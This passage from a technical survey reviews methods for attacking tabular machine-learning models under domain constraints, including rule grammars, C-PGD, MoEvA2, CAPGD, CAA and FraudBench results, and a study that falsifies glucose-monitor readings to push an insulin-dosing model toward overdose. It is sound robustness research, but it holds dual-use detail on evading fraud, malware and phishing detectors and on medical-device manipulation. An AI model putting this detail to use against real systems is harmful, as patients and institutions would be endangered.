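ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ≽ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A rule ω can be two rules joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), a comparison between two expressions, or a list of permitted values for a feature f. The sign ≽ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. An expression ψ can be a constant c, a feature f, two expressions joined by an arithmetic sign ⊕ (+, −, × or ÷), or xᵢ, the value that feature i had before the attack.

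There is no "if" in the language, but "or" can do the same job. If a web address contains "http", it must also contain a slash:

http ≤ 0 ∨ slashes > 0

An address with one "http" and no slash fails both halves, so it breaks the rule.

The loan formula takes more care. The grammar has no powers, so strictly a tester has to write (1 + R)^36 as a product of 36 factors. Call that product p. Lenders also round to the nearest cent, so an exact equality would reject the original record, whose unrounded instalment is 332.1431. Allowing a difference of one cent solves this:

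T = 36 ∧ I − L × R × p/(p − 1) ≤ 0.01 ∧ L × R × p/(p − 1) − I ≤ 0.01

The original record passes, but the record with the 9,000 loan fails by 33.21. If the lender also offers 60-month loans, the tester adds a second version with 60 factors and joins the two with ∨.

The term xᵢ lets a tester use the same language to state limits on the attacker. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), Simonetto and colleagues require f ≥ xᵢ for the number of connections, so the attack can't reduce it. Traffic with fewer connections could exist, but they assume this attacker can't produce it.

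Their software turns each rule into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, so the user only has to supply the rules. Writing them can still be a lot of work. They wrote 10 rules linking the 47 loan features and 360 linking the 756 botnet features. For Windows programs, they wrote only seven such rules for 24,222 features. One was that the number of individually listed imports can't exceed the total number of imports. Program files have far more internal dependencies than seven rules can cover, so a feature vector could obey all seven and still not match any program that runs.

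### Rules for real objects

A formula over features can't guarantee that a malicious program still works after it is edited. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define four constraints on the object itself, such as the program. They call the set of all objects the problem space, as opposed to the feature space. Here, z is the original object and T(z) is the object after a sequence of edits.

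The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. In Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on an Android malware detector, the attacker could add working code from harmless apps but not delete anything. Preserved semantics means the edited object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker chooses a set of tests and requires the original object z and the edited object T(z) to give the same result on each. Plausibility means that a person inspecting T(z) would take it for an ordinary object of its kind. Software usually can't judge this.

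Robustness to preprocessing means that the edits survive any automatic clean-up before the object reaches the model. For every clean-up step A that the attacker expects,

A(T(z)) = T(z)

Grosse and colleagues' malware attack, which only added features, does badly on this test. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could find and remove permissions that an app requests but never uses. Taken literally, though, the equation requires more than an attacker needs. Compression alters almost any image, but an attack still succeeds if the compressed image fools the model.

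Meeting all four constraints often changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Code that calls a new function needs valid inputs and may need extra libraries, and the detector may count those libraries as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here φ is the feature extractor, x the original feature vector and δ the change the attacker wanted. Suppose a detector flags any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 0.4. The attacker finds a feature that would lower the score by 0.5, to −0.1. But the code that produces this feature depends on a library that raises the score by 0.2, so the finished app scores 0.1 and the detector still flags it. The side effects might instead have lowered the score, and the same code might have had none in an app that already contained the library.

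In the loan record, cutting the loan by 1,000 lowers the instalment by 33.21, a side effect that is easy to calculate. For software, Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate side effects in advance. An attack on features that only just crosses the decision boundary is therefore a poor predictor of how a real program will be classified.

Tests on features can still be useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if some feature vector that obeys the feature-level rules also fools the model, so showing that no such vector exists rules out a real attack. The proof assumes that every permitted object obeys those rules, which is false if the rules are too strict. This may be why Eykholt and colleagues' feature-level attack on domain names did worse than editing the names themselves. Their limits on the features probably ruled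 out changes that real edits can produce.

A successful attack on the features guarantees a successful attack on the real input if the attacker can make every permitted feature change exactly, with no side effects. Attackers can do this when editing pixels, but rarely when editing programs.

### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise, so most testers get at least some of them from data. For example, Simonetto and colleagues set the range of each loan feature to the lowest and highest values among 915,000 training records. A real applicant with a higher income than anyone in the training data would therefore count as invalid.

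Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant to learn rules relating the fields of a record. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any training record breaks. Their example uses two fields of network traffic, the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the service. SSH (remote login) uses only TCP, NTP (clock synchronisation) uses only UDP, and DNS (which looks up internet addresses) can use either. The algorithm deletes the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is SSH" when it reaches a record of DNS over UDP. It keeps the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP", which correctly excludes SSH over UDP.

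Suppose the training data contains no DNS over TCP, which is real but less common. The learner then also keeps the rule "the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH", which rejects legitimate DNS connections over TCP. Conversely, a single corrupted record showing SSH over UDP would remove the rule that excludes that combination, and the learned rules would accept invalid connections.

The more values a rule can list for each field, the stricter the result. If a rule can list all but one, it can ban a single combination, and the algorithm ends up memorising the training data by banning every combination missing from it. To avoid this, Sheatsley and colleagues allowed only one value per field in their experiments, which gives the loosest rules. But the algorithm then can't learn their own example, because "DNS or NTP" lists two values. Each of the six rules it could still express fails on one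 of the four legitimate combinations, so the algorithm would delete all six rules and accept SSH over UDP.

Rules learned this way rejected only 1.7% of the genuine test records for network traffic and 0.45% of those for phishing websites, but up to 82% of the examples that PGD generated broke the rules. The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so Sheatsley and colleagues cut the network data from 41 features to 11. This made the learning practical but lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

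They also compared the learned rules with expert knowledge. The algorithm found, for example, that a connection refused at the outset carries no data. But it also learned a rule from failed connections that came almost entirely from attackers scanning a network for targets. That rule describes how those attackers behaved, so a different scan could break it with valid traffic.

### Measuring both kinds of error

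A good set of rules is what Sheatsley and colleagues call complete (it accepts every valid record) and sound (it accepts no invalid ones). In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured both properties of learned rules on data about a bank's customers. For completeness, they counted how many genuine test records the rules accepted. For soundness, they altered accepted records so that each broke one of four hand-written rules, then counted how many the learned rules rejected.

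They compared Valiant's algorithm with denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all be true together and can compare one record with another. For loans with the same rate and term, a denial constraint might be that a smaller loan can't have an equal or larger instalment. Comparing the 9,000 loan that has an instalment of 332.14 with the original 10,000 loan would show that it breaks this constraint. A 9,000 loan with an instalment of 320 is also wrong, but the constraint would catch it only if the data included another loan closer in size. The comparisons contain no arithmetic, so they can only approximate the formula.

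| Learned rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, loosest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, best balance | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, strictest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Even the best-balanced set rejected nearly one in eight genuine customer records and accepted a quarter of the broken ones. Valiant's algorithm, again with one value per field, accepted almost all the broken records despite its 51,000 rules.

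The hand-written rules weren't perfect either. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, but students can be married, and about 0.2% of the bank's genuine records break the rule. Experts, too, can mistake a strong tendency for a rule, but a reader can spot the mistake in a list of four rules, which is hardly possible with 5,000.

For industrial plants, the rules may come from physics that nobody has written out in full. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) looks for weights c for which the weighted sum of the readings, xᵀc, is close to zero for every record of normal operation. For example, if total debt is always mortgage debt plus card debt, the weights 1, −1 and −1 give exactly zero. At a water treatment plant, the average size of this sum was about 0.01 for normal test records and 0.17 for anomalous ones. On the Lending Club data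 it was 0.0033 for both classes, and the researchers used known rules there instead.

This method captures only linear relations, so it would miss the instalment formula. Nishad and colleagues accept a manipulated record if its sum is no more than one standard deviation above the normal average. This cut-off would also reject about 16% of normal readings if the sums followed a bell curve. Because the method learns only from normal operation, it can't distinguish an impossible reading from an unusual one, such as a real reading during a fault.

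### How bad rules distort a test

Rules that are too strict can make a model look safer than it is. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to make each invalid example valid, and counted the example as correctly classified if they failed. Any valid example that the rules wrongly rejected could therefore improve the model's score. They found that enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy, and concluded that domain constraints make models more robust.

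Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute this. On the same phishing dataset and with the same type of learned rules, their attack produced valid examples that fooled the model 87.6% of the time. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported at most 60%, so much of the apparent protection had come from using weaker attacks.

Missing rules have the opposite effect, because they let impossible inputs count as successes. To see how much this mattered, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected and used the attack to generate a new feature vector for each. They then tried to build the matching pages by hand, and in up to about 55% of cases they produced a working page that evaded the model. Adding the learned denial constraints did not improve on changing as few features as possible.

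The constraints captured obvious facts, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of link. For example, if every link on a page is empty, 20% of them can't lead to other websites. Without a rule against this combination, an attack can propose it and pass every check, and the problem appears only when someone tries to write the HTML.

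## Making the attack obey the constraints

The simplest way to enforce domain constraints is post-hoc filtering, which means running an ordinary attack, checking each result and discarding the invalid ones. A manipulated input that satisfies all the stated constraints is called a feasible example. Often the attack produces none. Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD against neural networks on 4,000 Lending Club loans and 389 records of botnet traffic. It changed the prediction for 22% of the loans and all of the botnet records, but none of the results were valid.

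An attack that ignores the domain's constraints won't reliably produce valid records. Silva and colleagues tried HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label, on network traffic. It set the connection state, a categorical feature, to values as high as 247,739. If no records are left after filtering out the invalid ones, a tester therefore can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack was just bad at producing valid records. Silva and colleagues' constrained version of the attack kept the categories valid and took little extra time.

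A mutability mask deals with one kind of rule in advance. The mask m has a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each frozen one, and the attack multiplies its proposed change Δ by the mask:

Δ ← m ⊙ Δ

The attack's own step then can't change a frozen feature. But the mask doesn't keep the other features consistent with each other or with the frozen ones, as the loan record showed.

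Some recent tests enforce even fewer constraints. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls its evasion method constrained PGD, but the method only limits the size of the change and keeps each feature within a range. It allows every feature to be edited and doesn't enforce types or relationships between fields.

### Why a solver couldn't rescue PGD

Simonetto and colleagues next tried to repair PGD's invalid results with Gurobi, a mathematical solver. For each result, Gurobi searched for a nearby record that obeyed the rules and stayed within the limit on total change. It found one for all of the botnet results and 2.4% of the loan results, but none of these records fooled the model.

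A small example shows how the botnet failure can happen. Suppose a borrower has a total debt of 100, with 60 in mortgage debt and 40 in card debt, and the model changes its answer when the total falls below 90. PGD lowers the total to 88 and leaves the other fields alone, which fools the model, but the two debts no longer add up to the total. The solver then finds the nearest valid record, which has a total of 92, with 56 in mortgage debt and 36 in card debt, and the model classifies it correctly. A total of 88, with 54 in mortgage debt and 34 in card debt, would have been valid and would have fooled the model, but the solver did not choose it because it was minimising the distance to PGD's answer and had no information about the model.

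The loan failures were different because a solution existed in every case: the original loan record is always valid and within the limit. The non-linear rules, such as the instalment formula, were presumably hard for Gurobi to solve.

Solvers can still be useful. Ben-Tov and colleagues' CaFA, which successfully attacked phishing detection, also uses one. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes how CaFA first changes each feature in a way that suits its type, then uses the solver to check the record against the learned rules. If the record breaks any, CaFA lets only certain features change to make it valid again, which preserves much of what the attack changed. The learned rules are probably also easier for the solver to handle because they contain comparisons instead of formulas.

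### Turning a rule into a penalty

After the solver failed, Simonetto and colleagues put the rules into the attack's objective. They translate each rule into a penalty function, which is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | \|ψ₁ − ψ₂\| |
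| ψ is one of ψ₁, …, ψₖ | Distance from ψ to the nearest permitted value |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | Sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | Smaller of the two penalties |

A borrower with 12 open accounts but only 9 accounts in total gets a penalty of 3. A loan of 9,000 that still has the instalment for a loan of 10,000 gets a penalty of |332.14 − 298.93| = 33.21.

The wording of a rule can change its penalty. Under the earlier rule for web addresses, "http ≤ 0 or slashes > 0", an address with one "http" and no slash has a penalty of 1 for the first half and τ for the second. Its total penalty is the smaller of the two, τ, which is close to zero. Writing the second half as "slashes ≥ 1" raises the total to 1. Both versions mean the same thing for whole numbers, but only the second makes the penalty large enough to steer the attack towards a valid address.

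C-PGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises. It looks for the change δ that gives the largest value of

l(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where h is the model's output, l the classification loss and ωᵢ the rules. Simonetto and colleagues built it on ART's version of PGD. One round is

xₖ₊₁ = Π[R(xₖ + α · sign(∇l(h(xₖ), y) − Σ ∇penalty(xₖ, ωᵢ)))]

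As before, α is the step size and Π brings the record back within the limit ε. The sum includes only convex penalties, which are bowl-shaped, so following the slope down leads to the lowest point. The function R directly repairs violations of the rules whose penalties aren't convex.

A penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. If the software records instalments in dollars, the penalty for the bad instalment is 33.21, far more than the violation is likely to add to the classification loss. If it records them in thousands of dollars, the penalty is 0.033, and breaking the rule improves the attack's overall objective whenever it raises the classification loss by more than that.

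Having many rules causes another problem for C-PGD, which follows the sum of all the gradients. When one rule pushes a feature up and another pushes it down, the sum may not point in a useful direction. Simonetto and colleagues blame this for C-PGD's complete failure on the botnet data, which has 360 rules. On the loan data, it succeeded for 9.85% of records, and doubling the number of iterations to 2,000 raised this only to 10.75%.

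Nishad and colleagues use augmented Lagrange multipliers, which adjust the weight of each penalty during the attack. In the usual form of this method, a constraint's multiplier grows as long as the attack violates that constraint, so a violation that was worth accepting early on is later penalized too heavily to keep. They report gains of 2.9% to 47.9% in success rate over the strongest earlier method. A tester can also use the weights to make some constraints stricter than others, but the final record still needs a validity check.

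### Repairing the record at every step

Repair changes the record directly instead of nudging the attack towards validity. Take the loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, with an instalment of 332.14. Suppose one attack step lowers the loan to 9,000 and raises the instalment to 340. The repair keeps the new loan amount, the rate and the term, and overwrites the instalment:

9,000 × 0.01 × 1.430769 / 0.430769 ≈ 298.93

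The next step starts from a loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 298.93, so the attack always stays close to the valid records. For a categorical feature, the repair sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. For example, a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard becomes a Visa.

The repair guarantees that the record obeys the repaired rule at that moment, but a later operation can break the rule again. Suppose the attack may change the instalment by at most 25. C-PGD applies this limit after the repair, which moves the instalment from 298.93 to 307.14 and breaks the formula. Its successor, CAPGD, repairs last, which preserves the formula but changes the instalment by 33.21, exceeding the limit. Neither order guarantees that the record satisfies both the limit and the formula, so the attack has to check both at the end.

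Repair can also erase progress. If the model relies mainly on the instalment, each gradient step will mostly change the instalment, and the repair will overwrite that change every time. A smaller loan would change the instalment as desired, but the gradient is computed as if the two fields were independent, so it may not reflect this.

URET avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients. Its users write dependency functions, which recompute linked fields after each edit. In Eykholt and colleagues' example, the third field of a record is the sum of the first two. The function takes the current record and the positions of the first two fields, writes the sum of their values into the third field and returns the new record. For a loan, a dependency function would calculate the instalment from the amount, rate and term. URET can then score the complete record, so the score for an edit to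 the loan amount also reflects the resulting change in the instalment.

A dependency function relies on its author supplying a correct formula, but some rules don't specify a calculation. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. If a manipulated input has 12 open accounts and 9 in total, the function could satisfy the rule by lowering the first number or raising the second. The author has to choose between them, and the choice affects which attacks the search can find.

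The order of repairs matters too. Suppose a lender also requires that the instalment be at most 10% of monthly income, and the borrower with the 10,000 loan earns 3,000. Lowering the instalment to 300 satisfies this rule, but recomputing it from the loan formula puts it back to 332.14. The attack can satisfy both rules by applying the formula first, then raising the income to 3,321.40 and leaving the formula's fields unchanged. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) repairs artificial tables in the same order, enforcing equations first and then inequalities while holding the fields in the equations fixed. Reversing the order brought back violations that earlier repairs had removed.

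### Evolutionary search

MoEvA2, Simonetto and colleagues' other attack, keeps validity separate from the other goals. For each candidate z made from an original record x, it calculates three numbers and tries to lower all of them:

g₁(z) = h(z), the model's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape

g₂(z) = ‖z − x‖ₚ, the size of the change

g₃(z) = Σ penalty(z, ωᵢ), the total violation

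The attack succeeds when g₁ is below the model's decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε and g₃ is exactly zero. The search works as follows:

1. Fill a population with copies of the original record.
2. Choose pairs of parents at random and swap stretches of features between them to make children.
3. Randomly alter the children's editable features, keeping each within its range.
4. Calculate the three numbers for every candidate and decide which ones to keep.
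5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of generations.

In step 4, MoEvA2 favors candidates that no other candidate beats outright. One candidate beats another outright if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Suppose two candidates change the input by the same amount. One has a probability of 0.3 and no violation, and the other has a probability of 0.2 and a violation of 0.5. Neither beats the other, so both can be kept. C-PGD would have to weigh the violation against the lower probability.

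MoEvA2 needs only the model's probabilities, so it also works on random forests, which have no usable gradient. The table compares it with the gradient attacks on neural networks. "Valid" means the attack found a record that obeyed the rules and stayed within the limit, and "both" means the same record also fooled the model.

| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fooled model | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fooled model | Botnet: both |
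|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD and solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On random forests, MoEvA2's success rate ranged from 5% for botnet traffic to 42% for loans.

Starting from copies of a valid record probably helps a great deal. A random change to the loan amount will almost never be paired with the correct change to the instalment, so the search may do best by changing only fields that aren't linked. This works if the model is sensitive to those fields, but it could miss attacks that need a different loan amount.

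MoEvA2 is also slow, and stopping it early can make a model look safe. On the botnet data, it succeeded for 13% of records after 100 generations, 99% after 500 and all of them after 1,000.

### CAPGD and the combined attack

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, returned to gradients with CAPGD, which stands for constrained adaptive PGD. It keeps C-PGD's objective, written here as L′, and carries over some of the previous movement, a technique called momentum:

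z = P[xₖ + η∇L′(xₖ)]

xₖ₊₁ = R(P[xₖ + α(z − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)])

P brings the record back within the limit ε, R is the repair, and η is the step size. Here α is 0.75 and sets the weight of the new step relative to the previous movement.

The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′, or if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best value of L′ hasn't improved since. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records. The repair handles only rules that set one field equal to an expression, such as the instalment formula.

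The improvement over C-PGD was large. On one type of neural network for loans, CAPGD cut robust accuracy (the accuracy after the attack, with invalid results counted as failed attacks) from 68.3% to 0.2%, while C-PGD had no effect. However, the test settings put C-PGD at a disadvantage. Both attacks ran for ten iterations, and with so few iterations C-PGD's schedule makes each step ten times smaller than the one before, starting at a tenth of ε. If the actual steps match the schedule, they add up to only about 11% of the permitted distance. C-PGD's earlier result of 9.85% came from 1,000 iterations.

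Repairing inputs during the CAPGD attack mattered only on the loan data, where it lowered one model's robust accuracy from 30.4% to 6.3%. It made almost no difference on phishing URLs and intensive-care records, probably because few of their rules have a form this repair can handle. On botnet traffic, CAPGD failed against all five models with or without repair.

The combined attack, CAA, sets aside records that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD, which needs less computation, on the rest. It then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. CAA counts a result as a success only if it obeys every rule, changes the prediction to a wrong one and stays within ε. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version that also included C-PGD. In the later tests, CAPGD succeeded on every record that C-PGD did, so dropping C-PGD did not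 lower the success rate.

In a comparison that also included a graph search, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where MoEvA2 failed, and MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 where CAPGD failed. MoEvA2 creates 100 candidates in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 per record, whereas CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points. CAA, which combines the two attacks, was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone. It also reduced robust accuracy the most, sometimes tied with MoEvA2, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses CAA as its standard attack.

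CAA's guarantee applies only to the attacks it reports. One botnet model's robust accuracy was 94% with 100 generations, below 40% with 200, and zero with 1,000.

### Refinement with a diffusion model

A newer method learns what valid records look like and uses that knowledge to guide the repair. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate a few steps of PGD with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data. Their method, CARDIFF, treats PGD's invalid record as a noisy version of a real one. After each denoising step, it moves the record a little further in the direction that reduces the total violation

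Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + … + c₆(x)²

where each c is the violation of one rule about the loan data.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Remaining violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the model more often than C-PGD, and its remaining constraint violation was about an eighth as large. But 1.8 is an average, so we can't tell from it how many records were fully valid. CAPGD's result is odd because the attack ends every step with a repair. Since Φ squares each violation, a few records with very large violations may account for much of that result.

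The accuracy column also seems to count invalid records as successful attacks. PGD produced no valid loan records in Simonetto and colleagues' tests, so under their scoring PGD would have left accuracy unchanged. CARDIFF's 39.8% therefore can't be compared with CAA's results. The method also needs rules with a usable gradient, which excludes most "if" rules unless the tester replaces them with smooth approximations.

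### Filtering and repair on the same models

The FraudBench benchmark (Zeng et al., August 2026) measures how much the choice between filtering and repair matters. It runs the same attack on the same models under three protocols, using four public datasets. Protocol A does not enforce the constraints. Protocol B filters Protocol A's results. Protocol C repairs the record after every step, either without a mutability mask (C1) or with one (C2).

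Zeng and colleagues took a 10% sample of each dataset and used 60% of it for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The main attack was CAPGD without its usual rules, run for ten steps. It could change each processed feature by at most 0.1, which for a numerical field means a tenth of a standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of 10,000, for example, the attack could lower a loan of 10,000 only as far as 9,000. They repeated everything with three random seeds (42, 123 and 456). The last three columns show the average number of valid records that changed the prediction of an undefended neural network.

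| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Filtering (B) | Repair (C1) | Repair and mask (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card fraud | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | Not run | Not run |
| IEEE-CIS, online payment fraud | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club, loan default | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov, simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

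CCFD serves as a control. Its publisher anonymised most of the fields, so it has no meaningful rules to enforce, and filtering changes nothing. Its results are also noisy because the test set contains only about ten fraudulent payments.

Under filtering, the loan model would have seemed almost impossible to fool with a valid record. Repair found more than 500 times as many successful attacks under the same limit on the total change to each feature. Surprisingly, adding a mask, which takes options away from the attacker, increased the number again. But on IEEE-CIS, the online payment data discussed earlier, the mask removed nearly all the attacks.

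Zeng and colleagues' filtered success rate helps to explain both results. It is the share of changed predictions that came from valid records:

filtered success rate = (changed and valid) / (changed)

For loans under repair alone, the rate was 0.732, so the attack changed 2,071.0 / 0.732 ≈ 2,829 predictions in total. With the mask, it changed 2,832.3, and all of those records were valid. The mask therefore kept the records valid with almost no effect on how many predictions the attack changed. The repair fixes only the instalment, so an unmasked attack can still break other rules, for instance by raising the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. The mask prevents this by freezing credit-bureau fields like these.

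On IEEE-CIS, the rate under repair alone was 0.474, or about 198 changed predictions. The mask again made every successful record valid, but left only 4.3 changed predictions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the loan model relies heavily on fields a borrower can influence, while the payment model relies on fields a fraudster can't.

The repair may also have hidden some attacks on the payment data. With a limit of 0.1, a Visa entry can fall from 1 only to 0.9 and a Mastercard entry can rise from 0 only to 0.1, so choosing the largest entry always restores Visa. If the limit applies to the category columns as described, no category under repair can change, and the test leaves out fraudsters who switch to a different type of card.

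FraudBench also reports PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks fraud or default above ordinary cases. For loans, it fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under each of Protocols A, C1 and C2. That is about the minimum, because with a fifth of loans in default, a model that ranks every default below every repaid loan scores roughly 0.11. PR-AUC was therefore the same for an attack with almost no valid results as for one with 2,832, so Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

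The PR-AUC after filtering is even less informative. Zeng and colleagues say that Protocol B removes invalid records before calculating it. But on IEEE-CIS, none of CAPGD's records were valid, and Protocol B still gives 0.433, the same score as without an attack. The software probably restores the original record whenever the manipulated one is invalid.

This matters because they also found that the protocol can change which model looks most robust. They compared the neural network with XGBoost, a common decision-tree method, and with an ensemble that averages those two and logistic regression. CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost doesn't have, so they used Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last under the unconstrained attack, and filtering reversed the order. On the loans, the top model changed from XGBoost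 to the ensemble.

On all three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores under Square Attack were within 0.003 of its scores without an attack. If the same is true of the other models, the filtered ranking mostly shows which model performs best without an attack. A bank that used this ranking to choose a robust model for IEEE-CIS would pick XGBoost, which the unconstrained attack damaged most.

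## Blood glucose prediction under a constrained attack

Blood glucose can rise or fall only so fast, so an attack can keep every reading within the possible range and still create a series that no body could produce. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan et al., 2024) used URET to attack a model that predicts blood glucose, and relied on the toolkit's constraints to keep the false readings within patients' physiological limits. Those constraints cover the level of each reading but not the change from one reading to the next, so some of the attacks counted in the high success rates may be physiologically impossible.

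### From a glucose reading to an insulin dose

A continuous glucose monitor estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin. Its readings lag behind blood glucose, typically by 3 to 12 minutes according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. In the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the monitor sends each reading over Bluetooth to a phone app, which passes it to a cloud server. A model on the server combines the recent readings with insulin doses, meals and other data, and predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app uses the prediction to suggest a dose of insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose, and either shows the dose to the patient or sends it to an insulin pump. *GlucoAgent* (2026) notes that some commercial pumps already use forecasts to adjust insulin automatically.

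A falsely high reading is more dangerous than a falsely low one because it can lead to hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can be fatal when severe. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* explains that large overestimates raise the risk of hypoglycemia because the system delivers insulin that the patient doesn't need.

The attacker in the study therefore wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low. The attacker has black-box access to the model and can change only the monitor's readings. A compromised phone also lets the attacker read, but not change, finger-prick measurements, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses. Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the pump and the server are secure, and point to known weaknesses in Bluetooth as a way to intercept the readings. The experiment used recorded data, with no physical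 monitor or phone.

URET's search needs many calls to the model, but Elnawawy and colleagues don't explain how an outsider could make them when the model is on a secure server.

### The stand-in model and its patients

The scenario is based on DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app that is one of many machine-learning products with US regulatory approval. Its algorithm is confidential, so Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a stand-in, a public forecasting model that Rubin-Falcone and colleagues published in 2020.

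The stand-in is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, with learned gates that control what it keeps. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the sequence backwards and combines the two passes. Both passes cover only past data, so the model has no access to the values it is predicting.

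The main measure of its accuracy is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(mean of (predicted − actual)²)

Glucose levels and prediction errors are both in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Rubin-Falcone and colleagues' model had an average root mean squared error (RMSE) of 18.2 mg/dL for predictions 30 minutes ahead and 31.7 mg/dL for 60 minutes. The average absolute errors were smaller, at 12.8 and 23.6 mg/dL, because RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight.

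The data came from the six people with type 1 diabetes whose records were added to the public OhioT1DM dataset in 2020. They were five men and one woman, aged between 20 and 80, according to *Data-driven blood glucose level prediction in type 1 diabetes*. *GlucoSense* reports that they used a Medtronic insulin pump and a Medtronic Enlite sensor, which recorded glucose every five minutes for eight weeks. Each person contributed about 10,000 training samples and 2,500 test samples. Eight weeks without interruption would have produced about 16,100 samples per person, so the records have substantial gaps.

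Elnawawy and colleagues attacked seven models, a personal one for each of the six patients and an aggregate one trained on all six patients' data. They list heart rate among the dataset's main features, but the wristbands these patients wore didn't measure it, as *Selection of Noninvasive Features in Wrist-Based Wearable Sensors* points out.

### What URET could change

The mutability mask is simple. Only the monitor's readings are editable, and everything else stays fixed.

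Each false reading must lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL in the fasting scenario, and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after meals, when glucose is naturally higher. Elnawawy and colleagues classify glucose above the lower limit in each scenario as high, and 499 is the highest level they found in the dataset. They report both scenarios for every patient and don't describe sorting the readings by time since the last meal, so the two scenarios may differ only in their thresholds.

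Each record has a field that marks whether a glucose reading is missing. If URET wrote 150 into an empty slot without changing that field, the record would contradict itself. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore link the two fields with a dependency. They say this stops the model from treating a missing reading as a glucose level of zero.

The attacker needs access to the other fields because URET uses the complete input to calculate the model's loss and rank the candidates. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that knowing a patient's meals and insulin doses could also help an attacker create believable readings, but they don't describe a rule that ties a false reading to either.

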